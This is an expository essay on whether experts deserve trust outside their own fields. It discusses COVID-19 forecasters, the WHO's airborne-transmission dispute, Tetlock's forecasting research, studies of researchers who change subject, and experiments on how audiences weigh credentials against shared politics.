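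Academic background did not separate good forecasters from bad ones. Ferguson had a doctorate in theoretical physics before he moved to epidemiology. Robin Hanson, an economist, warned in mid-February that hospitals had limited capacity, well before most people had heard of "flattening the curve". He also proposed deliberately infecting some people early, which horrified many readers. Youyang Gu, an independent data scientist, built a model that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cited alongside those of established groups. He fitted it to each day's reported deaths, so anyone could check his earlier forecasts against them.

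By October 2020, public health experts were also divided. Three professors, including the Stanford physician and health economist Jay Bhattacharya, wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed letting people at low risk build up immunity through infection while protecting the vulnerable. Levitt signed it. Other scientists responded in the John Snow Memorandum, calling this approach a dangerous fallacy. John Ioannidis (2022) compared the leading signatories of the two documents and found many highly cited scientists on both sides. Ioannidis was a prominent critic of lockdowns and has written papers with Levitt, and citations are a crude measure of who knows about epidemics. Even so, a layperson could not have settled the dispute by checking which side had credentials.

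### How the virus travels

On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". It said the virus spread mainly in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air. It therefore advised people to wash their hands and keep at least a metre apart.

Lidia Morawska, a physicist at Queensland University of Technology, had spent years measuring the particles that people breathe out. She thought the WHO was wrong, and in early April she and other specialists tried and failed to persuade its officials and advisers in a video call. The group included Linsey Marr, an engineer at Virginia Tech who had studied how influenza viruses survive and move in indoor air.

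Medical guidance commonly divided respiratory particles at five micrometres, or five thousandths of a millimetre. Anything larger was a droplet that soon fell to the ground, and anything smaller was an aerosol that could float. The physics doesn't support this. A small drop of water falls through still air at a speed of roughly

v = ρgd² / (18μ)

where d is its diameter, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the viscosity of air. By this formula a five-micrometre drop takes about 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres, which is plenty of time to cross a room. A drop of 20 micrometres takes about two minutes, and one of 100 micrometres takes about five seconds. Exhaled drops also shrink as they dry, and warm air rising from people's bodies can keep them up for longer.

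Marr worked with the historian Katherine Randall and others to trace the origin of the five-micrometre figure. Their paper, *How did we get here* (2021), goes back to William Wells, an engineer at Harvard who studied airborne infection in the 1930s. Wells put the boundary between falling and floating drops at about 100 micrometres. Later work on tuberculosis found that particles had to be smaller than about five micrometres to reach the deepest parts of the lungs, where that disease takes hold. Health officials appear to have later confused the two figures, and took the size limit for reaching the deep lungs as the limit for floating in air.

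In July 2020 Morawska and Donald Milton, a physician who studies airborne infection, published an appeal to health authorities to recognize that the virus could spread through the air. They and their supporters numbered 239 scientists. They asked for better ventilation and less crowding indoors, on top of existing precautions. Three days later the WHO conceded that it couldn't rule out airborne spread in crowded and badly ventilated rooms, but it went on treating close contact as the main route.

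The doubters had some evidence. Measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, spreads much faster than COVID-19 did in 2020, and people seemed to catch the new virus mostly from those near them. But airborne diseases needn't all be as contagious as measles, and exhaled particles, like cigarette smoke, are most concentrated near their source. Infection at close range therefore fits both theories, so the best evidence came from cases where their predictions differed. After one singer with symptoms attended a choir practice in Washington state on 10 March 2020, 52 of the other 60 people there became confirmed or probable cases. Heavy droplets alone do not easily explain so many infections. That summer, researchers in Florida reported infectious virus in hospital air more than four metres from a patient.

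Who counted as the outsider in this dispute depended on the question. Many doctors saw Morawska as a physicist telling them about infectious disease. But the WHO's claim that droplets were too heavy to float was about physics, and on that question Morawska and Marr were the specialists. They were less qualified to say how many particles a person must inhale to become ill, which is partly why it mattered that physicians and virologists had joined them. The number of signatures is weaker evidence, since the Great Barrington Declaration gathered thousands through an online form.

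The WHO began using the word "airborne" for COVID-19 on its website in December 2021. In April 2024, after a long consultation with scientists and health agencies, it replaced the division into droplets and aerosols with a single term, "infectious respiratory particles", which covers particles of any size. These spread "through the air" and infect people who inhale them or when they land on the eyes, nose or mouth. The WHO's former chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, had already said that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. People who discounted the aerosol scientists in 2020 as outsiders to medicine would have ignored sound advice to open windows and kept disinfecting tables.

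### Dissenters with relevant credentials

Robert Malone is harder to discount than Epstein or Levitt. He has a medical degree, and in the late 1980s he did early experiments on getting cells to take up messenger RNA, the molecule later used in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. He became one of the best-known critics of those vaccines and reached a huge audience through Joe Rogan's podcast. But his laboratory work gave him no special authority on how often vaccines harm people, which researchers study by comparing illness in large groups of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Few listeners could be expected to distinguish expertise in inventing part of a technique from expertise in measuring its safety.

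*Misplaced trust in expertise*, a philosophy paper, distinguishes people like Malone's audience from people who distrust science. It cites surveys in which 76% of American adults had confidence in scientists in 2016 and 77% in 2021. It argues that many people who believed false claims about the vaccines trusted experts but picked unreliable ones, such as Malone or the Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier. The paper's evidence that believers often cite such figures comes from its authors' experience. In *Who Speaks for Science?*, Allchin (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the material that dissenters publish. For example, protesters who blamed the pandemic on 5G phone masts carried placards declaring their belief in science.

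A study of Twitter provides better evidence about credentials. Mallory Harris, who wrote the open letter to Levitt, and her colleagues examined 7,720 accounts that were discussing COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021. *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter* (2024) reports that 9.8% of the individual English-language users in the antivaccine community presented themselves as medical professionals or scientists. These users received more likes and retweets than similar users without such credentials, and the advantage was about as large as in the provaccine community. A like doesn't show that anyone believed the message. The researchers also didn't sort these experts by how close their specialties were to vaccines, so the study doesn't show whether readers discounted the more distant ones.

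Broadcasters also helped decide whom the public heard. Ciccione, Lakhlifi and colleagues, in *The impact of commentators’ expertise and opinion in health communication*, note that talk show editors chose various kinds of experts to debate vaccination after health authorities had approved it. They told 1,984 French volunteers about an invented vaccine or heart test that was safe and effective, then showed them a comment on it from a journalist, a doctor or the medical community. Both the commentator's expertise and their opinion affected how much people trusted the comment. The opinion also had a smaller effect on whether people wanted to use the product, even though the researchers had told them to treat its safety as a fact. None of the commentators was an expert from another field, and most of the volunteers who gave their gender were women, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about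 how the public responded to someone like Levitt.

Other commentators exaggerated the danger. Eric Feigl-Ding, an epidemiologist who had worked mainly on nutrition and chronic disease, gained a very large following by warning about the virus early. Infectious disease epidemiologists told Nieman Lab that his posts were often needlessly alarming or wrong. Viewers who saw him introduced as an epidemiologist had no reason to suspect he was outside his field.

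Several dissenters now have official positions. Bhattacharya became head of the US National Institutes of Health, and in June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed Malone to the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. He also appointed Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at MIT. A listener who discounts experts for speaking outside their field would object first to Levi and would probably accept Bhattacharya. In *Jay Bhattacharya*, Faris quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci calling Bhattacharya "actually qualified" while conceding that many of his predictions were wrong.

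## How accurate experts are outside their field

Bhattacharya's record shows that a qualified person can predict badly, but one case can't show whether specialists usually predict better than experts from other fields. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected enough political forecasts to compare the two groups, and found that specialists were hardly more accurate.

### Tetlock's forecasters

AAI Foresight's *Generalists in Foresight* traces Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasts to a 1984 meeting of a US government advisory committee on relations with the Soviet Union, where he noticed that the experts contradicted each other about the Cold War and dismissed the views of equally qualified colleagues. Over the next twenty years he collected forecasts from 284 people who, according to the Journal of Accountancy, made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends.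 They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience in their field.

The experts estimated the chances of events such as a war between two countries or faster growth in an emerging market, mostly over the next one, three or five years. Some questions were within an expert's specialty and others were outside it. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) counts about 29,000 predictions, while AAI Foresight counts 82,361 probability estimates. The figures are compatible because a typical question had three possible outcomes and the expert gave a probability for each.

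Tetlock scored the forecasts for calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. She discriminates well if the events she rates as likely happen much more often than those she rates as unlikely. In symbols:

calibration error = (1/N) Σ n(p − f)²

discrimination = (1/N) Σ n(f − b)²

Here n is the number of outcomes to which she gave probability p, f is the share of those that happened, and b is the share of all N outcomes that happened. The sum runs over every probability she used.

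Suppose 100 of 300 possible outcomes happen. A forecaster who gives each a one-in-three chance is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so she tells a listener nothing about which ones to expect. A second forecaster gives 80% to 100 outcomes, of which 80 happen, and 10% to the other 200, of which 20 happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her discrimination is about 0.11. If she asserts only the outcomes she rates at 80%, she asserts 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, as the home-field expert did in the earlier examples.

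A third forecaster sorts the outcomes as the second does but gives probabilities of 100% and 0%. She discriminates equally well, but her calibration error is 0.02. A listener who knows that she exaggerates can adjust for it, but no adjustment would make the first forecaster's predictions useful.

In *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, Collins reports that Tetlock's experts barely beat a forecaster who gave every outcome a 33% chance. They were no more accurate on their own specialty than on other subjects. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his major finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. Collins notes that knowing a subject raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

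### Which claim deserves less weight

If specialists and outsiders do equally badly, the specialist's forecast deserves less weight than people usually give it. This is not a reason to trust outsiders more, because their forecasts still deserve little weight.

In the earlier example, a specialist's word raised the listener's estimate of a claim's probability from 20% to 67%, and an outsider's raised it only to 24%. If the claim is a political forecast and the specialist is no more reliable than the outsider, the listener was right to stop at 24% for the outsider and should have done the same for the specialist.

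Tetlock's experts may have been somewhat more informative than their scores suggest, because part of the problem was overconfidence, which listeners can correct for. The experts also had no training in using probabilities and no reward for accuracy. Tetlock's later research for the US intelligence community suggested that researchers can find and train much better forecasters.

*Long range subjective probability*, a follow-up using some of the same data, points out that reviewers have often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The Journal of Accountancy, for instance, compared them to monkeys throwing darts. But the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were terrible, so general knowledge of politics seems to have helped, while specializing in the country or subject in question added little.

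The follow-up also found an exception. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. So even within politics, how much to discount an outsider's view depends on the question.

Tetlock's outsiders were forecasting in areas close to their own. An expert on Soviet politics who forecasts a Canadian election has much more relevant knowledge than a chemist would. Ballantyne and Dunning expect skills to transfer less well the further experts move from their field, so Tetlock's results don't show that the chemist would do as well. Political forecasters also get slow and ambiguous feedback, whereas a cardiologist adjusting a patient's medication can often see within weeks whether it is working. Because the cardiologist has had a better chance to learn from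 her mistakes, her patient has more reason to trust her about hearts than Tetlock's readers have to trust a Soviet specialist about Soviet politics.

The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their specialty did. Those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many smaller ideas, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who knew one big thing and applied it everywhere. An audience might therefore judge an expert's accuracy better by how she reasons than by her job title, although hedgehogs probably sound more convincing on television.

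### Feeling like an expert

An expert can warn her audience that she has reached the limit of her knowledge only if she notices it. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested whether people who feel knowledgeable about a subject claim to know things that don't exist.

In one experiment, 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance and then of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were made up. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the made-up terms. Another study found the same pattern after accounting for how much people actually knew. In a different experiment, researchers warned 49 people that some terms would be made up, but those who felt knowledgeable still claimed more familiarity with the made-up ones.

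These results could mean that boastful people boast about everything. To test whether feeling knowledgeable causes the false claims, the researchers gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. The easy quiz made people feel better informed without teaching them much, and it made them more likely to say they knew of American places that don't exist.

None of this shows that professional experts overclaim, because the researchers classified people by how much they thought they knew, not by their training or careers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* makes this clear in its title, but a British Psychological Society summary goes well beyond the evidence in warning that "experts have a particular vulnerability" to overclaiming.

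The study is also limited evidence about experts who speak outside their field, because people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed about biology in particular, not about every subject. If real experts behave the same way, a biologist is most likely to overclaim on questions that sound like biology to her. Some of those questions will be outside her field, and she may not realize it.

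*The Curse of Expertise* (2016), by Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil, compared how well people expected to explain a topic with how well they thought they could after trying. People with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. Fisher and Keil think these people hadn't realized how much detail they had forgotten.

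Someone who took a physics degree years ago is very different from a working physicist, who uses the details every day. But an eminent scientist who has spent the last decade running an institute may resemble Fisher and Keil's graduates. She could be out of date even in her own field, where her audience would have no reason to discount what she says.

### Researchers who change subject

A much larger study, published in 2025, measured what happens when professional researchers move into new areas. Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and their colleagues at Northwestern University analysed 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015. They estimated how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same researchers' earlier work.

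The further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had, a pattern called the "pivot penalty". Nature Asia (2025) reports that after a large move, researchers found it harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to produce a paper among the 5% most cited. Patents showed a similar decline. Papers on COVID-19 generally attracted a lot of attention, but their impact also fell steeply as researchers moved further from their previous work.

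The penalty grew with distance, as Ballantyne and Dunning would expect, which is good evidence for discounting experts more the further they are from their field. But citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, not whether it was correct. Part of the penalty could come from discounting itself, if specialists ignore good papers by people they have never heard of. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an independent review, raises other possible explanations, such as changes in what journals want to publish, and criticizes the study for giving too little attention to the benefits of changing subject.

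### Problems that insiders couldn't solve

The best-known evidence in favour of outsiders comes from InnoCentive, the company that posted Eli Lilly's unsolved problems online. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms. Of the roughly 80,000 people registered on the site, 993 submitted solutions. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them and awarded prizes for 49 of the problems.

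Some of the winners came from unexpected fields. A firm whose toxicologists couldn't explain a result got the answer from a protein crystallographer, who used methods common in her field. Four people won prizes for different approaches to the same problem about delivering a food-grade polymer. They included an aerospace physicist and the owner of a small agricultural business.

A list of outsiders who won contests can be as misleading as a list of laureates with "Nobel disease", because it omits the outsiders who failed, just as the list of laureates omits those who succeeded outside their field. Suppose 900 outsiders and 100 insiders enter a contest, and 2% of the outsiders win compared with 10% of the insiders. Outsiders will make up 18 of the 28 winners, although each insider was five times as likely to win.

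Jeppesen and Lakhani avoided this mistake by comparing winners with people who had entered and lost. They asked entrants to rate how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it), and received 320 complete replies. Each step away from the entrant's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The effect was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded people who had worked in teams.

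Most of the entrants weren't working very far from their own fields. Their average rating was 2.9, where 4 meant the boundary of their field, and 65% had PhDs. Almost three quarters of the winners built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. Many of these outsiders seem to have recognized that something they already knew would work on somebody else's problem.

The problems and the entrants were both selected before the judging. Firms mostly posted problems that their own scientists had failed to solve, so the usual approaches had often been tried already and an unusual one had a better chance than normal. Entrants also chose which problems to attempt. *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing* points out that distance from a problem can discourage people from entering, and a chemist who has no idea how to approach a botany problem will probably not try.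 Jeppesen and Lakhani corrected statistically for people's decisions to enter, but they still warn that success might fall again at greater distances, among people who never entered.

A firm that has struggled to solve a problem therefore has good reason to invite outsiders to try. But the results don't justify believing an outsider who disputes a solution specialists have already found.

### After a leading scientist dies

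Outsiders may also stay out of a field because they don't want to challenge the people who dominate it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

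"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" divided the work of star scientists who had died into narrow subfields, typically of several dozen closely related papers, and compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a star's death, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than they would otherwise have done, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The increase was largest among the papers later cited most, at about 38% for the top 1%.

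Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The stars don't seem to have kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on panels awarding government research grants and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and his colleagues think a leading figure's presence was enough to put outsiders off.

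These newcomers' success is compatible with Wang and Jones's finding that researchers who move usually do worse. Wang and Jones measured the average paper's performance after a move, while Azoulay's team counted how many papers, including highly cited ones, appeared once a particular obstacle was gone. Newcomers could produce a larger number of important papers in total even if their typical paper did worse than a specialist's.

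Most of the newcomers were also biomedical researchers who had only moved between small subfields, a much smaller change than going from chemistry to clinical medicine. And the study counts only published papers. Nobody knows how many other outsiders submitted poor papers that reviewers rejected, or dropped bad ideas after a colleague explained the problem.

The deaths may not have made science as a whole more productive. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so they were probably doing less of their other work. A dominant scientist can also help a young field by getting people to build on each other's results.

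### Tested solutions and bare assertions

InnoCentive's records give a rough idea of how reliable outsiders' solutions were before anyone checked them. The 166 problems attracted about 10 submissions each, or some 1,640 in total, and only 75 won prizes. A few losing entries may have worked but lost to a better one. Still, a firm that accepted a random entry without checking it would usually have been disappointed, even though entrants spent an average of 43 hours on their solutions.

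A good test can make up for this. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of insiders' solutions work and only 2% of outsiders' do, and that a laboratory test passes 95% of the solutions that work and 1% of those that don't. After one pass, the insider's solution has a 91% chance of working and the outsider's has 66%. If both pass a second, independent test, the figures are 99.9% and 99.5%, so a firm can almost ignore the solver's field.

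The success of outsiders in science is therefore little reason to trust outsiders on television. Scientists soon tested the Alvarez group's claim about iridium, but geologists had to wait decades for a decisive test of Wegener's. In the meantime, it was reasonable for them to consider how much he knew about geology.

Testing also takes work, usually by specialists. InnoCentive's clients were willing to read hundreds of failed entries because they badly wanted a solution and had laboratories to test it. A member of the public who hears a chemist recommend a vitamin can't run a clinical trial. The cardiologist's patient can't wait for a test either, because he has to decide whether to sell his house before he can find out if she was right.

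## Experiments on whether audiences discount out-of-field experts

A patient who can't check his cardiologist's housing forecast has to judge it by what he knows about her. Several research teams have studied such judgments by showing people a claim or a biography and varying the speaker's field. People usually gave less credit to a speaker whose field didn't fit the subject. But the difference was often small, especially when they rated the claim rather than the speaker, and shared politics could easily offset it.

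### The right degree

Ballantyne has studied this question himself, with two psychologists. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 208 Americans rated how relevant 18 attributes would be to deciding whether someone was an expert on subjects such as nutrition, stock investments and abortion. They put personal experience, intelligence and moral character near the top. Education, a relevant degree and awards from other experts came slightly lower, and the expert's political preferences didn't rate highly.

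People don't always know what influences them, so the second study tested what does. The researchers gave 498 people short biographies of invented experts, one for each of six subjects. They randomly varied whether each expert had a relevant degree, had studied the subject for a long time, or had won recognition from other scientists, among other details. Because each detail varied independently of the others, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to people's trust.

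A relevant degree raised trust by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average rating above about 70% of the ratings given to experts without one. Long research on the subject added 0.54, and recognition from other scientists added 0.41. Where an expert had studied mattered far less than what they had studied, with a degree from an Ivy League university adding only 0.11 over one from a little-known college. A large public following added 0.09. There were exceptions, such as advice on stocks, where being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as having a degree in finance instead of classics.

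The study shows that people notice when a speaker's training doesn't fit the subject, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they discount the right speakers. An irrelevant degree doesn't make someone a trespasser. A classics graduate who has spent twenty years researching the stock market may well have the evidence and skill that Ballantyne's definition of an expert requires, so someone who trusts her less because of her degree may be discounting her too much.

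People also let one detail about an expert affect how they judged the others. When an expert had a relevant degree, they thought she had studied the subject for longer, attended a more prestigious university and received more public recognition, whatever her biography said about these things. They seem to have formed a general impression of her and adjusted the details to match it. Some of these guesses would be sensible if the biography left the details out, since a person with one qualification often has others.

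### Critics from another discipline

Three Australian experiments come closer to testing real experts who speak outside their field, because all the speakers were established scientists. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, gave each participant 16 news items of about 50 words. In each item, a scientist made a claim within their own field, such as that moonlight causes northern black swifts to fly very high. Another scientist then called the findings debatable.

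The researchers varied the second scientist's field. One critic, for example, was an evolutionary ecologist in some versions and a microbiologist in others. He was a professor in both, so a reader who paid attention only to that title would have treated them alike.

Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the first scientist and how much they believed the claim. The researchers began with psychology students, then repeated the experiment with an international online sample, in which South Africans were the largest group, and with an Australian sample.

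| Sample | Trust in scientist, critic from same field | Trust in scientist, critic from another field | Belief in claim, critic from same field | Belief in claim, critic from another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (105) | 5.83 | 6.54 | 5.54 | 6.19 |
| International online (110) | 6.03 | 6.55 | 5.94 | 6.24 |
| Australian online (105) | 6.55 | 7.05 | 6.37 | 6.83 |

In all three samples, a critic from another discipline did less damage than a specialist. The differences were modest, between 0.3 and 0.7 points, but a change of only a word or two produced them.

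The experiments can't show whether out-of-field critics reduced trust in the scientist at all. Every item included a critic, so we don't know how far participants would have trusted the scientist if nobody had objected. Participants may have ignored the microbiologist completely or given him half the weight of an ecologist.

The Australian sample also rated the critic's trustworthiness, giving him 5.52 when he was a specialist and 3.39 when he wasn't. This gap is over four times as large as the gap in their belief in the claim. One reason may be that the critic offered no argument. A specialist who says only that a finding is debatable gives readers little reason to change their minds, so his field can't have much effect on their belief in the claim.

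The critic's field affected trust in the first scientist only among participants who scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning. The first two experiments used a short quiz with questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses. The Australian sample took a harder test of reasoning about research.

Levy would expect something like this, because he thinks it takes expertise to see where fields end. But the knowledge involved seems closer to school science than to a doctorate. The result may instead reflect careful reading, since people who do well on such tests probably also read more carefully and so are more likely to notice that the critic is a microbiologist. Test scores made a reliable difference to belief in the claim only among the students.

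Half of the critics had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills or a rival theory to defend. The students rated the first scientist more trustworthy when the critic had an interest (6.32) than when he didn't (6.05), and their belief in the claim differed by about 0.4 points. In the other two samples, a critic's interest had no reliable overall effect on either rating.

The Australian participants did trust a critic with a vested interest less, by about one point, but they didn't take this into account when judging the scientist he was attacking. A mismatched field may be easier to take into account than a vested interest, because readers can see at once that a microbiologist doesn't study birds, but they have to work out for themselves why a pill company might want a particular finding to be wrong. When asked about the critics, these participants were right about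 the critic's expertise in about 14 of the 16 items and about his interests in only 12.

### Social scientists in the newspaper

The critics' fields in the Australian experiments were often far from the subject, but a French study tested disciplines that are much closer together. In *Talk social sciences to me*, Plantec, Cloarec and colleagues (2025) showed a representative sample of 1,080 French adults the beginning of a newspaper opinion piece on a business-related topic. Its author was an economist, a management scholar, a sociologist or a practitioner such as a business leader, depending on the version. A paywall cut the article short, and readers said whether they wanted to continue.

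In *Social Science Expertise Need Credible Engagement to Reach the Public*, an article for general readers, Plantec, Gibert and colleagues (2026) report that readers found scholars more credible than practitioners when the scholars wrote about their own discipline. The advantage "largely disappears" when scholars write outside it. They report a similar pattern in smaller repeat experiments in Britain and Spain.

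This is some of the best evidence that ordinary audiences discount experts who speak outside their field. Many people would struggle to say where economics ends and management begins, yet readers still responded to the difference. Their discount also seems to have been fairly moderate. A scholar outside her discipline lost her advantage over a practitioner, which is reasonable if she knows about as much as other educated people who comment on business.

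Readers also lowered their opinion of scholars who doubled as consultants, much as the Australian participants marked down a critic who seemed to have something to gain.

*The future might be female* (Bundi, Hanimann and colleagues, 2024), a Swiss experiment, asked 1,854 people to judge a professor quoted on climate change, who was described to some as an environmental physicist and to others as a sociologist. Both scored about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The estimated gap was 0.015 points, and the results rule out a difference much above a tenth of a point.

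The physicist and the sociologist were each qualified to speak on about half of the quotation, so rating them equally was sensible and does not show that people failed to discount. The claim that warming makes heat waves, heavy rain and droughts more intense falls within physics, while the claim that it aggravates poverty and terrorism falls within sociology. The introduction also described each professor as studying the consequences of climate change relevant to their own discipline. To find out whether people discount in such cases, researchers would have to ask about the two claims separately.

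Dolan (2025), in *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*, describes an experiment in which Rodrigo Reyes Cordova, of Sciences Po in Paris, gave 1,054 Americans four claims, on immigration and crime, taxes, genetically modified food and climate change. He attributed the claims to an expert in a particular field, to a "scientist" or to nobody. Overall, participants found claims somewhat more accurate when they came from an expert of any kind, mostly because of the claims on taxes and climate. The expert's field had no consistent effect.

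Part of the reason may be that the experts' fields weren't obviously unrelated to the claims. Conservatives, for example, found the climate claim more accurate when it came from either an environmental scientist or an agricultural scientist, both of whom might know something about it. The questions also differed, since Reyes Cordova asked whether the claim was accurate and Plantec's team asked about its author.

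Van Antwerpen's team had people rate both the critic and the claim, and the critic's field affected ratings of the critic much more than ratings of the claim. People may be willing to call a speaker unqualified and still let what he says influence them. If so, experiments that measure only opinions of the speaker will overstate how much audiences discount what he says.

### Experts who agree with us

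Most of these experiments used topics that few people feel strongly about, or hid the expert's opinion. In their third study, Güngör and colleagues used abortion as the topic and told some participants what the expert thought.

The 1,776 participants were Americans who called themselves pro-choice or pro-life. They read about a researcher who had written a bestselling book on abortion. In the qualified version, the researcher had a medical degree, had studied abortion since graduating and had written two earlier books. In the less qualified version, the researcher had a degree in mechanical engineering, had worked for a consulting company for ten years and had started studying abortion only three years before the book. A third of the biographies said the researcher was pro-choice, a third said pro-life and a third gave no view.

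When participants didn't know the researcher's views, they rated their trust in the medical researcher at 4.92 out of 7 and in the engineer at 3.98, almost exactly the middle of the scale. The engineer also had much less experience, so the difference in field can't explain the whole gap. In the second study, a relevant degree and long experience had almost equal effects, so perhaps each accounted for about half of the gap in the abortion study, but that study can't separate them.

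Agreement mattered more than the expert's field. An engineer who shared the participant's view scored 5.05, about the same as a medical researcher whose views were unknown. A medical researcher who disagreed with the participant scored 4.01, about the same as an engineer whose views were unknown, so disagreement cancelled almost all the advantage of relevant expertise.

Participants still noticed qualifications. They preferred the medical researcher to the engineer by about the same margin whether or not the researcher agreed with them. Strong moral convictions made participants care more about which side the researcher was on, but no worse at noticing the difference in qualifications. Pro-choice and pro-life participants were about equally biased.

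These people can be partly defended. Abortion is a moral question as well as a medical one, so a participant asked whether she trusts someone's opinion on it may reasonably consider his moral outlook. If she is already confident about the answer, she also has some reason to think a researcher who reached the same answer has better judgment.

But this defence doesn't cover the fact that participants also rated a researcher's academic background as more relevant to abortion when they agreed with him. An engineer's views on abortion don't change how relevant a degree in mechanical engineering is to it. Ko Cruz, writing for the University of California, Irvine, quotes Güngör's explanation that people can invent a preferred expert because they know what a good one should look like. Discounting out-of-field experts gives people little protection if, without noticing, they judge a field to be more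 relevant when they agree with the expert.

An earlier experiment tested whether political agreement affects trust on a subject unrelated to politics. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, had Americans sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". There was no rule to learn, so participants were right about half the time. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements.

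After each answer, participants saw an answer supposedly given by one of four other people, who were really computer programs. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one program was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, no better than chance. Participants saw about 20 of each program's answers on shapes and whether each was correct.

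They then rated how good each source was at the shape task, from 0 to 100:

| Source | Right about shapes | Rated skill, first experiment | Rated skill, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same politics, accurate | 80% | 75 | 72 |
| Same politics, guessing | 50% | 69 | 67 |
| Different politics, accurate | 80% | 63 | 62 |
| Different politics, guessing | 50% | 56 | 58 |

Sharing the participant's politics raised a source's rated skill by about twice as much as being good at the task. In both experiments, participants rated a like-minded source who was guessing above an accurate source who disagreed with them about politics.

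Next, participants chose which of two sources to consult on each new shape. Marks and colleagues told them they could earn a bonus for doing well, so they had a reason to choose the more accurate source. Every possible pair came up equally often. Someone who always picked the more accurate source would have consulted an accurate one 83% of the time, and someone choosing at random would have done so 50% of the time. Participants consulted an accurate source about 57% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the repeat.

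Participants also made poor use of good advice. An answer from a source who is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4, while the participants' own guesses were worthless, so they should have changed their answers every time an accurate source disagreed with them. In the first experiment, they did so 62% of the time if the source shared their politics and 58% if not. When the source was only guessing, they changed their answers 57% of the time if the source shared their politics and 42% if not.

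These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of politics somewhat. Participants reached the second stage only if they knew which sources were politically similar to them, and more than a third failed. They did not have to know which sources were accurate, so the researchers selected people who had noticed the politics. A source's record on twenty meaningless shapes is also harder to remember than whether the source agrees with you about the voting age.

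Still, the experiments rule out the defence available in the abortion study, because a person's politics can't help them recognize a blap. They also suggest how experts could gain an audience outside their field. If people think that someone who shares their politics is better at sorting shapes, they may well think his views on vaccines or the climate are better too.

Political views also affect which kinds of expert people trust. Reyes Cordova found that conservatives trusted all the experts less than liberals did, but that the gap was smaller for economists and agricultural scientists than for sociologists and environmental scientists. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a much larger study with 7,800 participants, also found that the strength of the link between ideology and trust varies by scientific occupation. If a conservative gives little weight to a sociologist's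 views on economics, it may therefore be hard to tell whether he does so because economics is outside her field or because he has less trust in sociologists generally.

### Thirty-one thousand signatures

In most of these experiments, researchers told participants the expert's field or training, but real audiences often hear only that someone is a scientist. The best-known example is the Global Warming Petition, which a small private institute in Oregon began circulating in 1998. Its signers declare there is no convincing evidence that human greenhouse gas emissions are causing, or will cause in the foreseeable future, catastrophic warming. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote a covering letter. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition, partly because the accompanying article looked like one from the Academy's journal.

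More than 31,000 Americans have signed the petition rejecting the consensus on climate change. Signing required only a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject. The organizers list about 10,000 signatories under engineering and general science, about 3,000 under medicine, and only 39, or about one in 800, under climatology. Climatology is a narrow category, but adding the meteorologists and atmospheric scientists brings the total only to about 500. The organizers disclose these figures, but someone who hears that 31,000 scientists reject the consensus is unlikely to look them up.

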